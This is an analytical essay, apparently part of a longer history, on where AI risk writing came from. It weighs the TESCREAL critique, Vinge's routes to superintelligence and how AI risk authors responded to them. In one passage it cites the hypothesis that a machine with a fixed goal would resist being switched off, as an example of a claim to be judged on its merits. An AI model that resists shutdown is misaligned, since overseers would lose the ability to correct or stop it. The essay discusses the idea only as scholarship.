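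In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarizes a paper by Gebru and Torres that distinguishes two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to change populations by controlling reproduction, while those in the second wave look to genetic technology and usually leave the choice to parents. Gebru and Torres think racism, ableism and other first-wave attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols.

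Parts of this lineage are easy to document. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. Yudkowsky sent *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropian and transhumanist mailing lists on the day he published it. It is much harder to show that attitudes passed from one group to the next along with the vocabulary, or that they affected what anyone concluded about AI.

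Several critics object to treating seven movements as one. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative, pointing out that an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Brennan also thinks Torres often presents the bundle as a single ideology. Oliver Habryka, who runs the Rationalist site LessWrong, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist." James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for a transhumanist think tank, called the idea a conspiracy theory that combines mutually contradictory beliefs.

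These are good objections to a claim about everyone in the seven movements. They matter less for the few authors who shaped early AI risk writing, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom both called themselves transhumanists. People can also inherit an idea from a movement without accepting the rest of it.

If eugenic ancestry were decisive, the movement should have favored the biological route of breeding or engineering more intelligent people, yet Yudkowsky turned to machines before he was twenty. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page introducing the paper, partly answers this objection. The paper is about how AGI became a dominant goal, so Gebru and Torres do not need to explain why writers on AGI's dangers neglected genes.

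Their argument could also apply to those writers. People who approve of enhancement might see it as a benefit and so leave it off a list of dangers, which would fit its return as a proposed remedy. But in 1998 Yudkowsky, already a transhumanist, considered the period of enhanced people the most dangerous part of the Singularity. He also saw AI as a benefit, yet he included it in his later list of dangers.

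A comparison with writers from other backgrounds would test the extended argument. If people who came to the subject without transhumanism wrote more about the dangers of enhancement, the movement's origins probably made a difference. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent his career on neural networks before he began warning about AI, also concentrates on machines. This is only one case, but it suggests that anyone who works with the technology can come to focus on machines.

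### Refuting a claim and criticizing an agenda

The history of an idea cannot make it false. Whether a machine with a fixed goal would resist being switched off depends on the machine, and the calculation gives the same result even if a eugenicist does it. To refute the claim that the machine would resist, a critic has to find a false premise or build a machine that behaves differently.

The history of how experts came to agree can affect how much weight their agreement deserves. Suppose each independent expert who accepts a claim doubles the odds that it is true. Ten experts would then multiply the odds by 1,024, but if nine of them simply learned the claim from the tenth, all ten would only double the odds. Many AI risk authors read the same mailing lists and then the same book, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent experts would be. That is a reason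 to re-examine their arguments, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

A research agenda is a choice about what to work on, so critics can object that it serves the wrong people or leaves out good alternatives even if every claim its supporters make is true. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), for example, argues that talk of AGI has mired the field in controversies instead of helping researchers agree on goals. That objection would stand even if AGI were possible. Gebru and Torres's recommendation to build systems for defined tasks is also about an agenda, and researchers can judge it without accepting the seven-part history.

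History is most useful for finding routes that people set aside without giving a reason. In those cases, the critics' jobs and methods may be the best explanation available. The fact that critics worked at an AI institute hardly matters if they gave a good argument against a route.

### Which routes received an answer

AI risk authors replied to most of what Vinge proposed, though some replies were short or addressed only part of a route.

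| Route | Main replies | Left largely unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom on its speed and limits | The danger of an enhanced elite, until authors discussed it in 2025 |
| Interfaces | Bostrom on surgery and the limits of the brain | How far ordinary software and displays could go |
| Networks of people and computers | Bostrom's short argument that they would probably improve gradually | Vinge's case that they might come first and guide what followed |
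| Digital Gaia | None in Bostrom's comparison of paths | Whether it is likely, and how dangerous it would be |

The biological route therefore received the fullest answer, although it had the most embarrassing history. The answer on networks was weaker. When Finney raised the group mind in 1998, Yudkowsky answered as if it were a form of brain surgery, saying that the methods he knew took years and had to begin in infancy to be really effective. That is a fair objection to neurosurgery but not to networks, which Vinge had listed as a separate route and which adults can join in an afternoon.

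Vinge had a good opportunity to get a better answer in October 2012, when he argued for group minds and warned about Digital Gaia at the Institute's Singularity Summit. The moderator introduced his 1993 essay as an argument about "superhuman artificial intelligence", but Vinge spent most of his time on other routes. The transcript records two audience questions, one about how group minds would reduce other risks and one about brain emulation. Neither challenged his case for group minds or his warning.

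In November the Institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. On 6 December, less than eight weeks after the talk, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit. According to Timelines, Joshua Fox praised the sale because the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the Institute. In April 2013 the renamed institute said it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research on friendly AI. These changes were not a reply to Vinge, but they removed the Institute's main occasion for hearing about routes it did not study.

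Bostrom's 2014 discussion of networks is the closest thing to a reply in a major work. It applies to much of what Vinge said about crowds, but not to a world in which ordinary objects sense, communicate and act. Recent research on networks of AI agents covers related failures, but in far more capable machines.

An AI risk author may have answered Vinge in a blog comment, a recording or a private letter. If a reply dealt directly with embedded processors, Digital Gaia would no longer count as an unanswered route. Even if nobody replied, that would not mean anyone suppressed the idea, since few short conference talks by novelists get a written response.

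The usual reasons for dismissing the other routes do not rule out the one that relies on processors embedded in objects. Companies embed them because customers find them convenient, so progress does not have to wait for children to grow up or for surgeons to make implants safe. Vinge guessed in 2012 that the world was about 5 percent of the way to having a processor in every artifact.
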